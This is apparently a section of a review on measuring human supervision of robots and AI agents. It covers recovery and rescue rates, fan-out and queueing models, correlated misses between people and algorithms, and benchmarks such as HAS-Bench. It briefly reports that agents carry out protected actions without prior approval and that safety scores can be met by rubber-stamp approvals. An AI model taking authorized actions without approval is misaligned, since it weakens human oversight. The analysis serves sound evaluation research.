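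Wu and colleagues measure recovery in software agents by having an agent attempt tasks alone, then repeating the tasks with a simulated human as an equal partner. The rescue rate is the proportion of tasks the agent failed alone that succeed with the simulated human. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent, the rate was 65.4% on research tasks, which works out to 17 of 26 failures.

On airline bookings, the same model's rescue rate was 7.7% (2 of 26 failures), but overall success fell from 5 of 31 tasks to 3 because four of the five tasks the agent had solved alone went wrong once the human took part. The rescue rate omits these losses because its denominator includes only tasks the agent had failed alone. When Wu and colleagues gave the simulated human a still more active role in coding and research, it rescued 27 further tasks and broke 13. A recovery rate should therefore be reported with the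 number of successes that the same intervention spoiled. Letting the agent retry its failed tasks alone would also help, since some might succeed on a second attempt without human help.

Two robots can have the same recovery rate and the same time to recover and still differ in the harm they do meanwhile. Waiting 37 seconds on a sidewalk is a nuisance, and waiting 37 seconds in a traffic lane may cause an accident. If $c(x_t)$ is the cost per second of being in state $x_t$, the damage between the failure at $t_0$ and the recovery at $t_1$ is

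$$D = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} c(x_t)\, dt$$

Agreeing on $c$ is difficult because it has to put blocked pedestrians, scratched paint and injuries on one scale. Reporting them separately may be more honest. Some recoveries also don't last. If a robot gets free of a kerb, is stuck on it again twenty seconds later and then gets free again, a simple count records two failures and two recoveries, which is a perfect score. A benchmark can avoid this by counting a recovery only if the same failure doesn't return within a fixed time, such as five minutes.

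The denominator causes the most trouble, because it consists of failures, and a better system has fewer and different ones. Suppose two invented systems each attempt the same 1,000 tasks:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on easy tasks | 80 | 0 |
| Recovered | 72 | – |
| Failures on hard tasks | 20 | 20 |
| Recovered | 6 | 8 |
| Recovery rate | 78% | 40% |
| Failures without recovery | 22 | 12 |

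System Y never fails on easy tasks, recovers more often than System X from failures on hard ones, and leaves only about half as many failures unresolved. But its recovery rate is about half that of System X, because System X has many easy failures to recover from. Wu and colleagues run into a related problem when they compare recovery across task types. They advise comparing only within a type, since each has its own set of failures.

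One remedy is to count unrecovered failures per hour or per task instead of per failure. Another is to inject the same failures into both systems, so that both are tested on equally hard cases. This only covers failures that the testers anticipated.

Incident rates also depend on how exposure is measured. Oh and colleagues count how often drivers left the track per minute of driving, but count collisions per minute spent close to another car, because a driver alone on the track can't hit anyone. A filter that keeps drivers well away from other cars would do very well on collisions per minute of driving. Keeping away would not improve its collision rate per minute at close range, which might even look worse if the few remaining close encounters were the difficult ones.

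## What mathematical models say about adding a human

A mathematical model of supervision calculates how often failures would occur, given a few assumptions about the person and the machine. It is the cheapest kind of evidence because it needs no participants, and it can show which quantities matter before anyone builds a test. The arithmetic is usually correct, but whether the result holds for a real robot depends on the assumptions, and often one of them accounts for most of the result.

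### Noticing and responding within the time budget

The simplest model splits a rescue into two steps. The supervisor has to notice the hazard, and her action has to take effect before the time budget runs out. With $p$ for the probability that she notices, and $L$ and $B$ for latency and time budget as before,

$$P(\text{rescue}) = p \cdot P(L \leq B \mid \text{she notices})$$

A common choice for latencies, with their long tail of slow responses, is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the latency follows a bell curve. With median $m$ and log-spread $\sigma$ (the standard deviation of the logarithm), the second factor is

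$$P(L \leq B \mid \text{she notices}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(B/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard normal distribution into a probability.

In an invented example, a supervisor notices 90% of hazards and has 3.7 seconds to respond to each. Her median latency is 2.5 seconds, with a log-spread of 0.5. She responds in time to about 78% of the hazards she notices, so she prevents about 71% of all failures. If her median latency were 3.5 seconds, still within the time limit, she would prevent only about 49%. Faster responses can't raise the figure above 90%, because she doesn't notice the other 10% of hazards.

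The time budget is often easier to change than the person. The invented delivery robot from earlier had 5 m of free space at 2 m/s, which left 2 seconds to intervene, and this supervisor would prevent 29% of such collisions. At 1 m/s the robot needs 0.25 m to stop, so the time budget grows to 4.75 seconds and she would prevent 81%, an improvement that training is unlikely to match.

The calculation assumes every hazard leaves the same amount of time to respond. Suppose instead that half of the hazards leave 2 seconds and the other half leave 5.4 seconds. The average is still 3.7 seconds, but the supervisor with a median response time of 2.5 seconds prevents 57% of failures instead of 71%, because the shorter time on fast hazards causes more failures than the longer time on slow hazards prevents. A benchmark that reports only the average time budget would not show this drop.

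The model's assumption of a fixed chance of noticing is also doubtful. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that operators may take anywhere from seconds to minutes to realise that a vehicle needs attention. The proportion of hazards they notice in time therefore depends on the time budget, and a value of $p$ from one test may not apply to another. The model also counts every timely action as a rescue. If only 80% of the supervisor's actions were correct, her 71% would fall to 56%.

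### How many machines one person can supervise

Companies rarely want to pay one supervisor per robot, so the next question for theory is how many robots a person can handle. The classic answer uses two averages. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time, $NT$, as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time, $IT$, is the expected time the person needs to bring the robot back to peak performance. While one robot runs unattended, the person can help others. If three interactions fit into one neglect time, the person can manage those three robots plus the original one. The maximum number of robots is called the fan-out:

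$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive essentially the same formula from the fraction of a person's attention that each robot demands, $IT/(IT+NT)$. The fan-out is the inverse of this fraction. They use interaction effort in place of interaction time because nobody can observe exactly when a user is thinking about a robot. If a hypothetical delivery robot runs for 19 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, it takes up 5% of its supervisor's attention, so she could supervise 20 of them.

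Crandall and colleagues present this as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. For a mixed fleet, they compare each robot's neglect time with the team's interaction times. If any robot can't safely wait while the person deals with the others, the team is infeasible.

The true number is likely to be lower, for several reasons. A supervisor who turns to a robot must first work out its situation, and Crandall and colleagues point out that its performance may keep falling while she does. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula assumes ideal switching between robots and ignores false alarms. The interaction time also probably grows with the size of the fleet. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing,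 solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to check, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ more. If these delays raised the interaction time in the example from 1 minute to 1.5, the fan-out would drop from 20 to under 14.

Neglect time, too, depends partly on the user. Olsen and Wood first measured it without users, by placing a simulated robot at random, giving it a goal and timing how long it kept making progress. The results were consistently too high. Real users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they didn't trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Activity time fitted their data better, but it depends on the user's trust as well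 as on the robot.

For safety, the threshold in the definition of neglect time matters most. Fan-out studies usually set it in terms of progress, such as speed toward a goal, so a robot can meet it while on course to hit a van. Olsen and Goodrich also note that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, as does giving it a command language so elaborate that each instruction takes far longer to write. A safety version of the formula would need a threshold at the edge of the safe set and a stricter measure than an average, since a robot that usually runs safely for 19 minutes may still become unsafe after two.

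Cummings and Mitchell keep the formula but add the time a robot spends waiting for attention, $WT$:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

A robot may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs help. If the delivery robots wait an average of 1 minute, the fan-out falls from 20 to 10.5. In a simulation in which one operator supervised four military drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because of lost situation awareness. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the reduction was 36%. Better automation shortens the queue but doesn't guarantee that the operator knows which drone is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell treat even the corrected number as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, rather than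 a prediction.

### Queues of robots waiting for help

Queueing theory predicts the first part of the wait from how often robots call and how long each call takes. In the simplest model, M/M/1, calls arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, and one person answers them one at a time at an average rate $\mu$. Each "M" stands for "memoryless", which means that the time already elapsed since the last call (or since the current one began) doesn't help to predict when the next call will arrive (or the current one will end). The person is busy for a fraction $\rho = \lambda/\mu$ of the time, and the mean wait before she turns to a call is

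$$W_q = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}$$

Suppose that, on average, each delivery robot calls every 20 minutes and a call takes 1 minute. With 10 robots, $\lambda$ is 0.5 calls per minute and the mean wait is 1 minute. With 15 robots the mean wait is 3 minutes, and with 18 it is 9 minutes. At 20 robots, the fan-out from the simple formula, calls take up all of the supervisor's time and the queue in this model grows without limit. Because calls arrive at random, long queues form well before that point.

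The NASA paper *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) applies the M/M/1 queuing model to one remote pilot who handles radio calls for several air taxis. It cites earlier research in which operators of multiple drones performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. If those limits also applied to the delivery robots, one supervisor should oversee between 8 and 14 of them.

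Saephan and Sadler acknowledge that the assumptions are restrictive, but argue that they suit this case. Each aircraft makes its calls at fixed points on its route, but calls from many aircraft at different stages of flight arrive more or less at random. Their assumption about the length of calls fits less well. In M/M/1 the standard deviation of call length equals the mean, because some calls are very long. In their recordings with four aircraft, calls lasted 14.6 seconds on average with a standard deviation of only 5.8 seconds. For call lengths that vary this little, a standard correction cuts the predicted wait by about 40%. On the other hand, they start timing when the pilot presses the talk button, so they leave out the time needed to work out which aircraft should call next. That time is part of what Olsen and Wood expect to grow with the fleet.

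A different assumption makes the 9-minute wait so dramatic. M/M/1 keeps the rate of calls constant however many robots are already waiting, whereas a stopped robot doesn't usually get into new trouble. If each robot instead runs for 19 minutes on average after it receives help, and can't call again while it waits, the waits are much shorter:

| Robots | Mean wait, M/M/1 | Mean wait if stopped robots make no new calls |
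|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 min | 0.7 min |
| 15 | 3 min | 1.5 min |
| 18 | 9 min | 2.3 min |

With 18 robots, this change alone cuts the predicted wait by three quarters. But both columns assume that robots get into trouble independently, so the simple model is not always too pessimistic. If a street closure or a network fault stops ten robots at once, the last of them waits about 9 minutes, even if the supervisor was idle beforehand. Operators probably care more about such incidents than about the average wait.

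For a hazard with a time budget of a few seconds, whether the supervisor is free matters far more than the length of the queue. In the M/M/1 model, she is free with probability $1-\rho$, which is one half with 10 robots. If she would prevent 71% of failures when free, and can't drop a call once she has taken it, she prevents only about 35%. Letting urgent calls interrupt routine ones would help, but the robot would have to detect that its call is urgent. For fast hazards in a shared fleet, most of the protection therefore has to come from the algorithmic safeguard. The supervisor contributes mainly to recovery, where waiting delays the robot but need not cause a collision.

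### When the person and the algorithm miss the same hazards

The strongest theoretical case for a hybrid safeguard is redundancy. If the algorithm misses 10% of hazards and the person misses 20%, and their errors are independent, both miss only $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$. Without independence, the calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{algorithm misses}) \cdot P(\text{person misses} \mid \text{algorithm misses})$$

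If the person misses half of the hazards that the algorithm missed, both miss 5%. Separate tests of the person and the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases:

| Out of 1,000 invented hazards | Independent errors | Dependent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm misses | 100 | 100 |
| Person misses | 200 | 200 |
| Both miss | 20 | 50 |

The two kinds of miss in the right-hand column have a correlation of only 0.25, which many researchers would call weak, but it multiplies the failures by 2.5. With the same individual miss rates, the number of joint misses could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

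A supervisor's errors can depend on the algorithm's. Fog can hide a van from both if they rely on the same camera. The supervisor may also pay less attention when the algorithm hasn't raised an alarm, which links their errors even if they look at different evidence.

Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that safety benchmarks should judge the human and the AI system as a pair. The paper criticises LabSafety Bench, which tests whether AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The benchmark's developers considered current models unsafe to deploy, partly because none exceeded 70% accuracy in hazard identification. Radpour replies that a model which finds 70% of hazards is still useful to a researcher who finds 80%, because a hazard now goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the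 researcher alone. For a tired researcher who finds only half the hazards, the model would reduce misses from 50% to 15%. Radpour expects the errors to be largely uncorrelated when the AI system acts as an adviser or auditor, because it doesn't get tired or become used to sloppy practice.

A component's accuracy alone can't establish whether the whole arrangement is safe. However, the 6% figure comes from multiplying the model's 30% miss rate by the researcher's 20%, which assumes that their errors are independent. A benchmark would have to demonstrate that independence. If the researcher missed half of the hazards that the model missed, the pair would miss 15%. If she missed two thirds of them, the pair would miss 20%, the same as the researcher alone. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case and gives uncritical deference to a wrong AI output as the main example. Radpour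 asks for benchmarks that measure joint detection, error correlation and whether people act on the AI's advice.

The last of these matters because the multiplication also assumes that one catch is enough. Unlike an automatic brake, which works whether or not the supervisor agrees, an adviser prevents nothing if the researcher ignores it. In Radpour's example, the researcher misses 20 of every 100 hazards, and the model catches 14 of those 20. If she acts on only half of the model's warnings, 13% of hazards get through instead of 6%. Radpour treats false alarms mostly as friction, but if they are frequent, she could learn to dismiss warnings and so miss more hazards too.

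Measuring how much the person's misses depend on the algorithm's takes many seeded failures. With 100 seeded failures and an algorithm that misses 10% of them, researchers can observe the person's response to only about 10 algorithm misses. If the person also misses 5 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the person's miss rate in such cases runs from about 19% to 81%, so the rate at which both miss could be from 2% to 8%. Estimating the person's rate to within 10 percentage points would take around 1,000 seeded failures, or a set chosen to contain more of the failures that the algorithm misses.

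### Scores that combine performance and human time

Some researchers put the cost of supervision into a single formula, so that an algorithm can decide when to call for help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, study a robot that learns from a supervisor's corrections and asks for them when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. They define the supervisor's burden under a rule $\pi$ for switching control as

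$$\text{Burden}(\pi) = C(\pi) \cdot \big(L_{\text{switch}} + I(\pi)\big)$$

$C(\pi)$ is the expected number of switches from robot to human control in an episode. $L_{\text{switch}}$ is the total delay of switching to human control and back, and $I(\pi)$ is the expected number of actions the supervisor takes per intervention. Both are in time steps, with one action per step. This is the same calculation as in the earlier comparison of Robots A and B, where each takeover added some seconds of orientation.

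The robot should imitate the supervisor as closely as possible while keeping the burden below a limit. This is hard to optimise directly, so ThriftyDAgger lets the user set a target rate of interventions and adjusts the robot's thresholds for requesting help to match that rate. Limiting the number of switches limits the burden only if the switching delay makes up most of it. With a delay of 100 steps, ten interventions of 5 actions each create a burden of 1,050 steps, and doubling their length adds less than 5%. With a delay of 2 steps, the same doubling raises the burden from 70 steps to 120. Like the takeover times discussed earlier, the burden formula leaves out the time the supervisor spends watching between requests.

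For fleets, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose the return on human effort, which divides what the robots achieve by the human time spent helping them:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M \, R_{\text{total}}}{N \, (1 + T_{\text{human}})}\right]$$

$M$ is the number of humans and $N$ the number of robots. $R_{\text{total}}$ is the reward the fleet earns while it operates, summed over all robots and time steps. $T_{\text{human}}$ is the total time humans spend helping robots, calculated by summing the number of humans at work in each time step. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible runs.

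The ratio makes sense for comparing ways to assign the same people to the same robots, but it can mislead when comparing different teams. If a company doubles the number of supervisors and the new ones never do anything, the score doubles, because $M$ doubles while the human time in the denominator stays the same. The underlying model also assumes that supervisors are identical, always know what is going on and switch between robots without delay, although that delay is a central term in the burden formula. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of identical supervisors but keeps the score.

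A more serious problem for safety is what counts as reward. In the *Fleet-DAgger* experiments, a robot earns 1 for each completed task and 0 otherwise. A failure costs only the human time needed to reset the robot and the work it misses meanwhile. Consider two invented fleets, each with ten robots and one supervisor, where the reward is the number of deliveries and human time is in hours:

| | System P | System Q |
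|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 900 | 850 |
| Collisions | 2 | 20 |
| Time spent helping robots | 30 h | 10 h |
| Return on human effort | 2.9 | 7.7 |

System P calls the supervisor before risky crossings, while System Q calls her only after a robot gets stuck. System Q has ten times as many collisions and completes fewer deliveries, but its score is more than twice as high because it uses a third of the human time. Subtracting a penalty for each collision from the reward would reverse the ranking only if the penalty were as large as the reward for about 28 deliveries, so the ranking depends on what penalty someone chooses.

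The effect seen in the invented fleets also appeared on a simulated task in which a robot hand turns a cube. The method with the highest return on human effort needed more resets after dropped cubes than its rivals. Hoque and colleagues mention minimising such violations as an alternative objective for safety-critical settings. A benchmark could also set a limit on failures and compare the return on human effort only among systems that meet it. With a limit of five collisions, System Q would not qualify, however little of the supervisor's time it used.

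## Benchmarks that simulate the human

The models in the previous section reduce a supervisor to a few numbers, such as her chance of noticing a hazard and her median latency. Simulation benchmarks can instead have a script, a trained policy or a language model act in her place, so researchers can run the same test thousands of times without recruiting anyone. What researchers can learn about human supervision from the test depends on what the simulated human can do. Some well-known benchmarks for safe control don't include a simulated human.

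### From no human to recorded movements

Suites for safe learning, such as Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, score a machine on the reward it earns and the cost of breaking constraints, for example by driving into an obstacle. The usual task is to find a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \leq d$$

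where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at time step $t$, and $d$ is the total cost the designer will tolerate. These scores suit an algorithmic safeguard that works alone. Response latency and workload don't arise, because nobody supervises the machine. The scores also show little about failure recovery. If the cost counts collisions, a delivery robot that backs away and drives on has the same cost as one that lies on its side until a technician arrives.

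Suites that include people differ in how much those people move. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) describes two caregiving simulators, AssistiveGym and RCareWorld, in which the person mostly keeps still. HandoverSim replays recordings of a hand that picks up an object, offers it to a robot and then stops moving. Thumm and colleagues wanted a person who stays active throughout. Their suite has eight tasks for a person and a robot arm, including handovers, lifting something together and hammering. Each task uses 8 to 15 motion-capture recordings of real people to drive the simulated person's movements.

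A recording can't respond to the robot. If the robot is late for a handover, the recording has to pause, and a person who suddenly freezes looks unnatural. Thumm and colleagues therefore play a stretch of the recording back and forth while the person waits. If the waiting starts at time $t_I$, the moment of the recording on display at a later time $t$ is

$$t_A = t_I + \sum_{i=1}^{D} v_i \sin\big((t - t_I)\,\omega_i\big)$$

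with amplitudes $v_i$ and frequencies $\omega_i$ that vary at random between runs. The person sways around the waiting pose until the robot reaches its next sub-goal, and then the recording continues. This makes for a convincing colleague but a useless supervisor. The simulated person waits for as long as the robot needs and never corrects it or presses a stop button. Their response latency is part of the script, so measuring it would only recover what the researchers put in.

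The safeguard in this suite is an algorithm. One action of the learned controller may last 200 milliseconds, which is too long to leave unchecked when a person's hand is nearby, so the safeguard splits it into 25 shorter steps. Before each step, it plans a stopping manoeuvre and calculates everywhere the person and the robot could be before the robot stops. The robot takes the next step of its intended path only if it could still stop safely afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. For handovers, which require contact, the safeguard instead slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before it can touch the person.

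Thumm and colleagues tested learning methods on six of the eight tasks. The robot learned to reach for a target and to pick up and place objects, but it did not learn to take an object from the person or stack objects with them under any method. The published results consist of success rates and rewards, and omit how often the safeguard intervened, although the software could easily log this. A robot that keeps clear of the person by itself could therefore score only as well as one that the safeguard constantly has to stop.

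In another test, a robot trained on seven of the nine recordings for the lifting task did only slightly worse on the two it had not seen. This suggests that it can handle variation between recordings, but none of the nine shows a person changing their behaviour in response to what this robot does.

The strongest argument for simulating the human is that it saves time. Thumm and colleagues evaluated the robot every 200,000 actions, which took roughly an hour of computing at about 17.6 seconds per 1,000 actions. At 200 milliseconds per action, a real person would have had to work with the robot for 11 hours between evaluations. Other suites let real people take part through virtual reality, but Thumm and colleagues reject this approach for training a robot from scratch because it would take too long.

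### A hundred robots and ten simulated supervisors

Hoque and colleagues built the Interactive Fleet Learning Benchmark to test ways of sharing a few supervisors among many robots. The supervisors are simulated humans who can take over from the robots. Hoque and colleagues first used the return on human effort in this benchmark. In their main experiments, 10 supervisors oversee 100 robots working at the same time for 10,000 time steps. In two of the three environments, a humanoid or a four-legged robot has to walk without falling, and in the third, a robot hand has to turn a cube without dropping it. All 100 robots share one policy, which starts from 5,000 recorded examples and learns from every takeover.

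Each supervisor is a software controller that has already learned the task by trial and error. If the robot it is helping has failed, it performs a reset, which always takes five time steps. Otherwise, it steers the robot for at least five time steps. It always has access to the robot's state and switches between robots without delay. Users of the benchmark can also connect a remote-control interface for real people.

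The experiments compare five rules for deciding which robots get help:

| Rule | Who gets help |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Only robots that have failed, and only a reset |
| Random | Robots chosen at random |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | Uncertain robots, then failed ones |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | Robots that are uncertain or likely to miss their goal, then failed ones |
| C.U.R. | Failed robots, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of failing |

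The software estimates uncertainty by training several neural networks on different samples of the data and measuring how much their proposed actions disagree. Hoque and colleagues' own proposal, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty and risk), also leaves failed robots where they are for the first 250 to 2,500 time steps, depending on the environment. During that period it uses the supervisors for takeovers, because a robot early in training will soon fail again after a reset but can learn from a takeover. This makes sense in a simulator, but on a sidewalk the failed robots would be in pedestrians' way.

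C.U.R. completed the most tasks and had the highest return on human effort in all three environments. It also needed the fewest resets in the two walking environments, though not with the cube. In the abstract, Hoque and colleagues report a gain in return on human effort of up to 8.8 times, but they don't name the environment or the rival rule. Since every rule had the same number of robots and supervisors, this means that C.U.R. completed 8.8 times as many tasks per unit of human time as some other rule in the most favourable comparison, not that one person could supervise 8.8 times as many robots or that failures fell by that factor.

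A follow-up test gives a better idea of where the gains come from. Hoque and colleagues took the policies that the robots had learned under each rule and ran them for another 10,000 time steps. Supervisors could now reset failed robots but not take over. The table shows completed tasks, with resets in brackets, averaged over three training runs:

| Rule during training | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Robot hand |
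|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint (no takeovers) | 0 (11,925) | 33 (1,134) | 70 (523) |
| Random | 746 (340) | 207 (232) | 7,360 (2,954) |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 (570) | 257 (109) | 3,032 (1,765) |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | – | – | 4,296 (1,398) |
| C.U.R. | 771 (289) | 257 (64) | 6,033 (2,344) |
| Simulated supervisor steers every robot | 894 (115) | 293 (1) | 21,609 (1,202) |

Having takeovers at all brings by far the largest improvement. Random takeovers produced a humanoid almost as good as the one trained with C.U.R., and a robot hand that completed more tasks than the one trained with C.U.R. The comparison is fair because the random rule was designed to use about as much human time as C.U.R. Much of the 8.8 ratio may therefore come from comparison with a weak baseline, such as the fleet that received only resets. However, the humanoid and hand results measure what the robots learned,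 not the return on human effort.

C.U.R. has its clearest advantage with the four-legged robot, which needed 64 resets under C.U.R. and 232 under the random rule. With the robot hand, C.U.R. led to fewer resets than the random rule but also to fewer completed tasks, and resets per completed task were almost the same (0.39 and 0.40). The simulated supervisors also make mistakes. They dropped the cube 1,202 times when they steered every hand themselves (last row).

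The benchmark measures intervention as the total time supervisors spend on robots, which is also its only measure of workload. For failure recovery, it records how long failed robots stand idle. Response latency is only the time a robot waits for a free supervisor, because a free supervisor responds at once. In the follow-up test, robots trained with C.U.R. were idle for 5.0 time steps per reset in each environment. No failed robot had to wait for a free supervisor, so the recovery time was just the reset duration that Hoque and colleagues had set.

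Simulation makes it easy to vary the number of supervisors, which would be expensive with real people. Hoque and colleagues ran C.U.R. with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 supervisors for the same 100 robots. A single supervisor couldn't keep up, because robots failed faster than it could reset them. In the walking environments, 50 supervisors achieved little more than 25, and 10 gave the highest return on human effort. A real fleet would probably need more, since real supervisors take time to notice a problem and work out what has happened.

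### A language model as the human

HAS-Bench, a July 2026 benchmark for software agents by Wu and colleagues, uses the language model GPT-4.1 to simulate a person who can talk. The model's instructions set out what the person wants, what they know and how they behave. The 397 tasks comprise 115 in coding, 100 in telecom support, 94 in retail, 31 in airline bookings, 30 in research and 27 in bargaining. Failure means a wrong booking or a broken program rather than a collision, so the benchmark is only distantly related to the robot suites, but its simulated human has a much richer role.

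The person can take part in three ways. They can supply missing information (clarification), comment on a draft or plan (feedback), and approve, block or take over an action (control). Wu and colleagues define five levels of human involvement and test three of them:

- At A1, full automation, the agent works alone and doesn't know of anyone it could ask.
- At A3, equal partnership, the agent can ask for information, feedback or approval, and the person mostly responds to such requests.
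- At A4, agent-assisted work, the person also volunteers information. In the experiments, this is a prewritten message that arrives at a fixed turn.

From A1 to A3, the share of tasks solved rose by 8.4 percentage points on average over five models. The differences between models are large:

| Agent's model | Change in share of tasks solved, A1 to A3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +16.9 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +13.7 points |
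| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.2 points |

These figures weight the six domains equally, so 27 bargaining tasks count as much as 115 coding tasks. Weighting every task equally would give an overall mean of 8.6 points, which is practically the same.

A model can receive plenty of human input without benefiting from it. When Llama 3.1 8B was the coding agent, the simulated human contributed 41% of the steps, but the model solved no more tasks than it had alone and often produced nothing that Wu and colleagues could evaluate. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, consulted the simulated human very little on research tasks. It usually delivered a proposal but solved none of the tasks at either level.

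The average gain is a poor measure of how much a human would help with ordinary work, for two reasons. First, Wu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the person matters. They instructed language models to review every scenario and reject any that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete just as well alone. Second, customers in the retail, telecom and airline tasks hold information that the agent needs. An agent at A1 can't ask for it, so part of the gain comes from being able to ask the customer what they want. Wu and colleagues recognise this problem and leave these domains out when they compare A1, A3 and A4 in more detail.

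All five models were more than a year old when the benchmark appeared, and much stronger ones are now available. Stronger models could change the result in either direction. A stronger agent fails less often alone, which leaves fewer failures for the human to fix, but it may also make better use of help, as GPT-4.1 did compared with Llama 3.1 8B.

The main safety result is a gain of 26.9 points from A1 to A3, averaged over the five models, on 35 tasks with protected actions, which require a person's authorization. A run counts as safe if the agent carries out no protected action without prior approval. At A1 nobody can give approval, so any protected action makes the run unsafe, however sensible the action may be. Some of the gain therefore follows from how the benchmark defines safety.

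Under the same definition, the safety rate would be 100% if the agent always asked and the simulated human approved every request without reading it. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the control channel, the rate did reach 100%, compared with 51% for clarification alone and 54% for feedback alone. But with control alone, GPT-4.1's average task score on these 35 tasks was 38.6%, the lowest of the seven channel combinations they tried. The safety rate shows whether agents ask before they act. To measure whether the person can tell a harmful request from a harmless one, a benchmark would need to seed failures among the requests and count hits and false alarms.

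The 27 tasks that a more active human rescued and the 13 it broke, mentioned earlier, come from the step from A3 to A4 with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The two domains fared differently:

| | Coding (115 tasks) | Research (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at A1 | 45 | 4 |
| Solved at A3 | 60 | 20 |
| Solved at A4 | 73 | 21 |
| Rescued from A3 to A4 | 19 | 8 |
| Broken from A3 to A4 | 6 | 7 |

The extra message fixed more tasks than it broke in coding, but in research it fixed and broke about equally many, including 7 of the 20 that the agent had solved at A3. A language model that reviewed the 13 broken tasks attributed 7 to premature intervention and 6 to redundant or distracting input. Bad timing is unsurprising because the message arrives at a fixed turn, whatever the agent is doing. A real person who could see the agent's work might well have waited. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once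 per level, so some of the changes in both directions could be chance.

The intervention rates are harder to interpret. As noted earlier, the human's share of the steps in research tasks is either 19.9% or about 7%. Coding has a similar gap, with 32.2% in the main results and about 22% in the comparison of levels. Wu and colleagues give one formula and don't explain the gap. A constant scaling factor can't explain it, because the higher figure is about 1.5 times the lower one in coding and nearly 3 times in research. A separate test on 60 tasks from all six domains found a rate between 31% and 34%, close to the average of 31% in the main results, so the comparison of levels seems to be the outlier. It may count additional agent steps, such as calls to software tools, which would lower the human's share.

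The figures within that comparison presumably use the same counting method, so the changes should still be meaningful. From A3 to A4, the human's share of the work rose from 22% to 27% in coding. In research it doubled from 7% to 14%, with a net gain of one task.

HAS-Bench also measures failure recovery, through the rescue rate described earlier, and part of workload, through counts of human steps and requests. A language model rated the agent's requests for approval in coding at A3 on a scale from 0 (needless) to 1 (well justified), and the average was 0.15. A real supervisor might soon start approving such requests without reading them. HAS-Bench doesn't measure response latency, because the agent pauses until the person answers. Such a pause is usually acceptable when booking a flight but not when a robot is in front of a reversing van.

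### How well simulated humans stand in for people

A useful simulated human should at least give similar results when a different model plays the part. Wu and colleagues tested this on 60 tasks, 10 from each domain, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Who plays the human | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nobody (A1) | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 |

The simulated human helped in every case, and Wu and colleagues conclude that their main results are, if anything, conservative. That is fair for the direction of the effect, but the gain varies from 7 tasks to 15 depending only on which model plays the human. A stronger model isn't necessarily a more helpful human, since GPT-4.1-mini outdid GPT-4.1. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, solved tasks rose from 5 to 7 when it also played the human, and to 13 when GPT-4.1 did. Reports of a gain from human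 involvement should therefore name the model that simulated the human, just as laboratory reports of an intervention rate should describe the operators.

The instructions given to the simulated human matter at least as much as the model. For each domain, Wu and colleagues wrote three personas with the same goals, knowledge and authority but different manners. In coding, they were a novice who says little, a senior reviewer who gives detailed comments, and a very impatient developer. The share of coding tasks solved differed by 21.8 points between the best and worst personas, more than the 13 points that GPT-4.1 gained in coding from having a human involved. In bargaining, the difference was 63 points. The human's share of the steps differed by no more than 4 points in any domain, so the intervention rate would not have shown that the persona had changed.

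This sensitivity would matter less if the simulated humans were known to resemble real ones. Wu and colleagues had three of four human reviewers rate each of 79 sampled scenarios for realism and technical soundness, and 91.1% of the scenarios passed. But a simulated human can still behave unrealistically in a realistic scenario. Wu and colleagues describe the match between simulated and real behaviour as a separate question and report no test of it. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 both simulates the human and judges the results, and it also powers one of the five agents. Wu and colleagues outline a check of its judgments against human ratings on 600 items but don't report the outcome.

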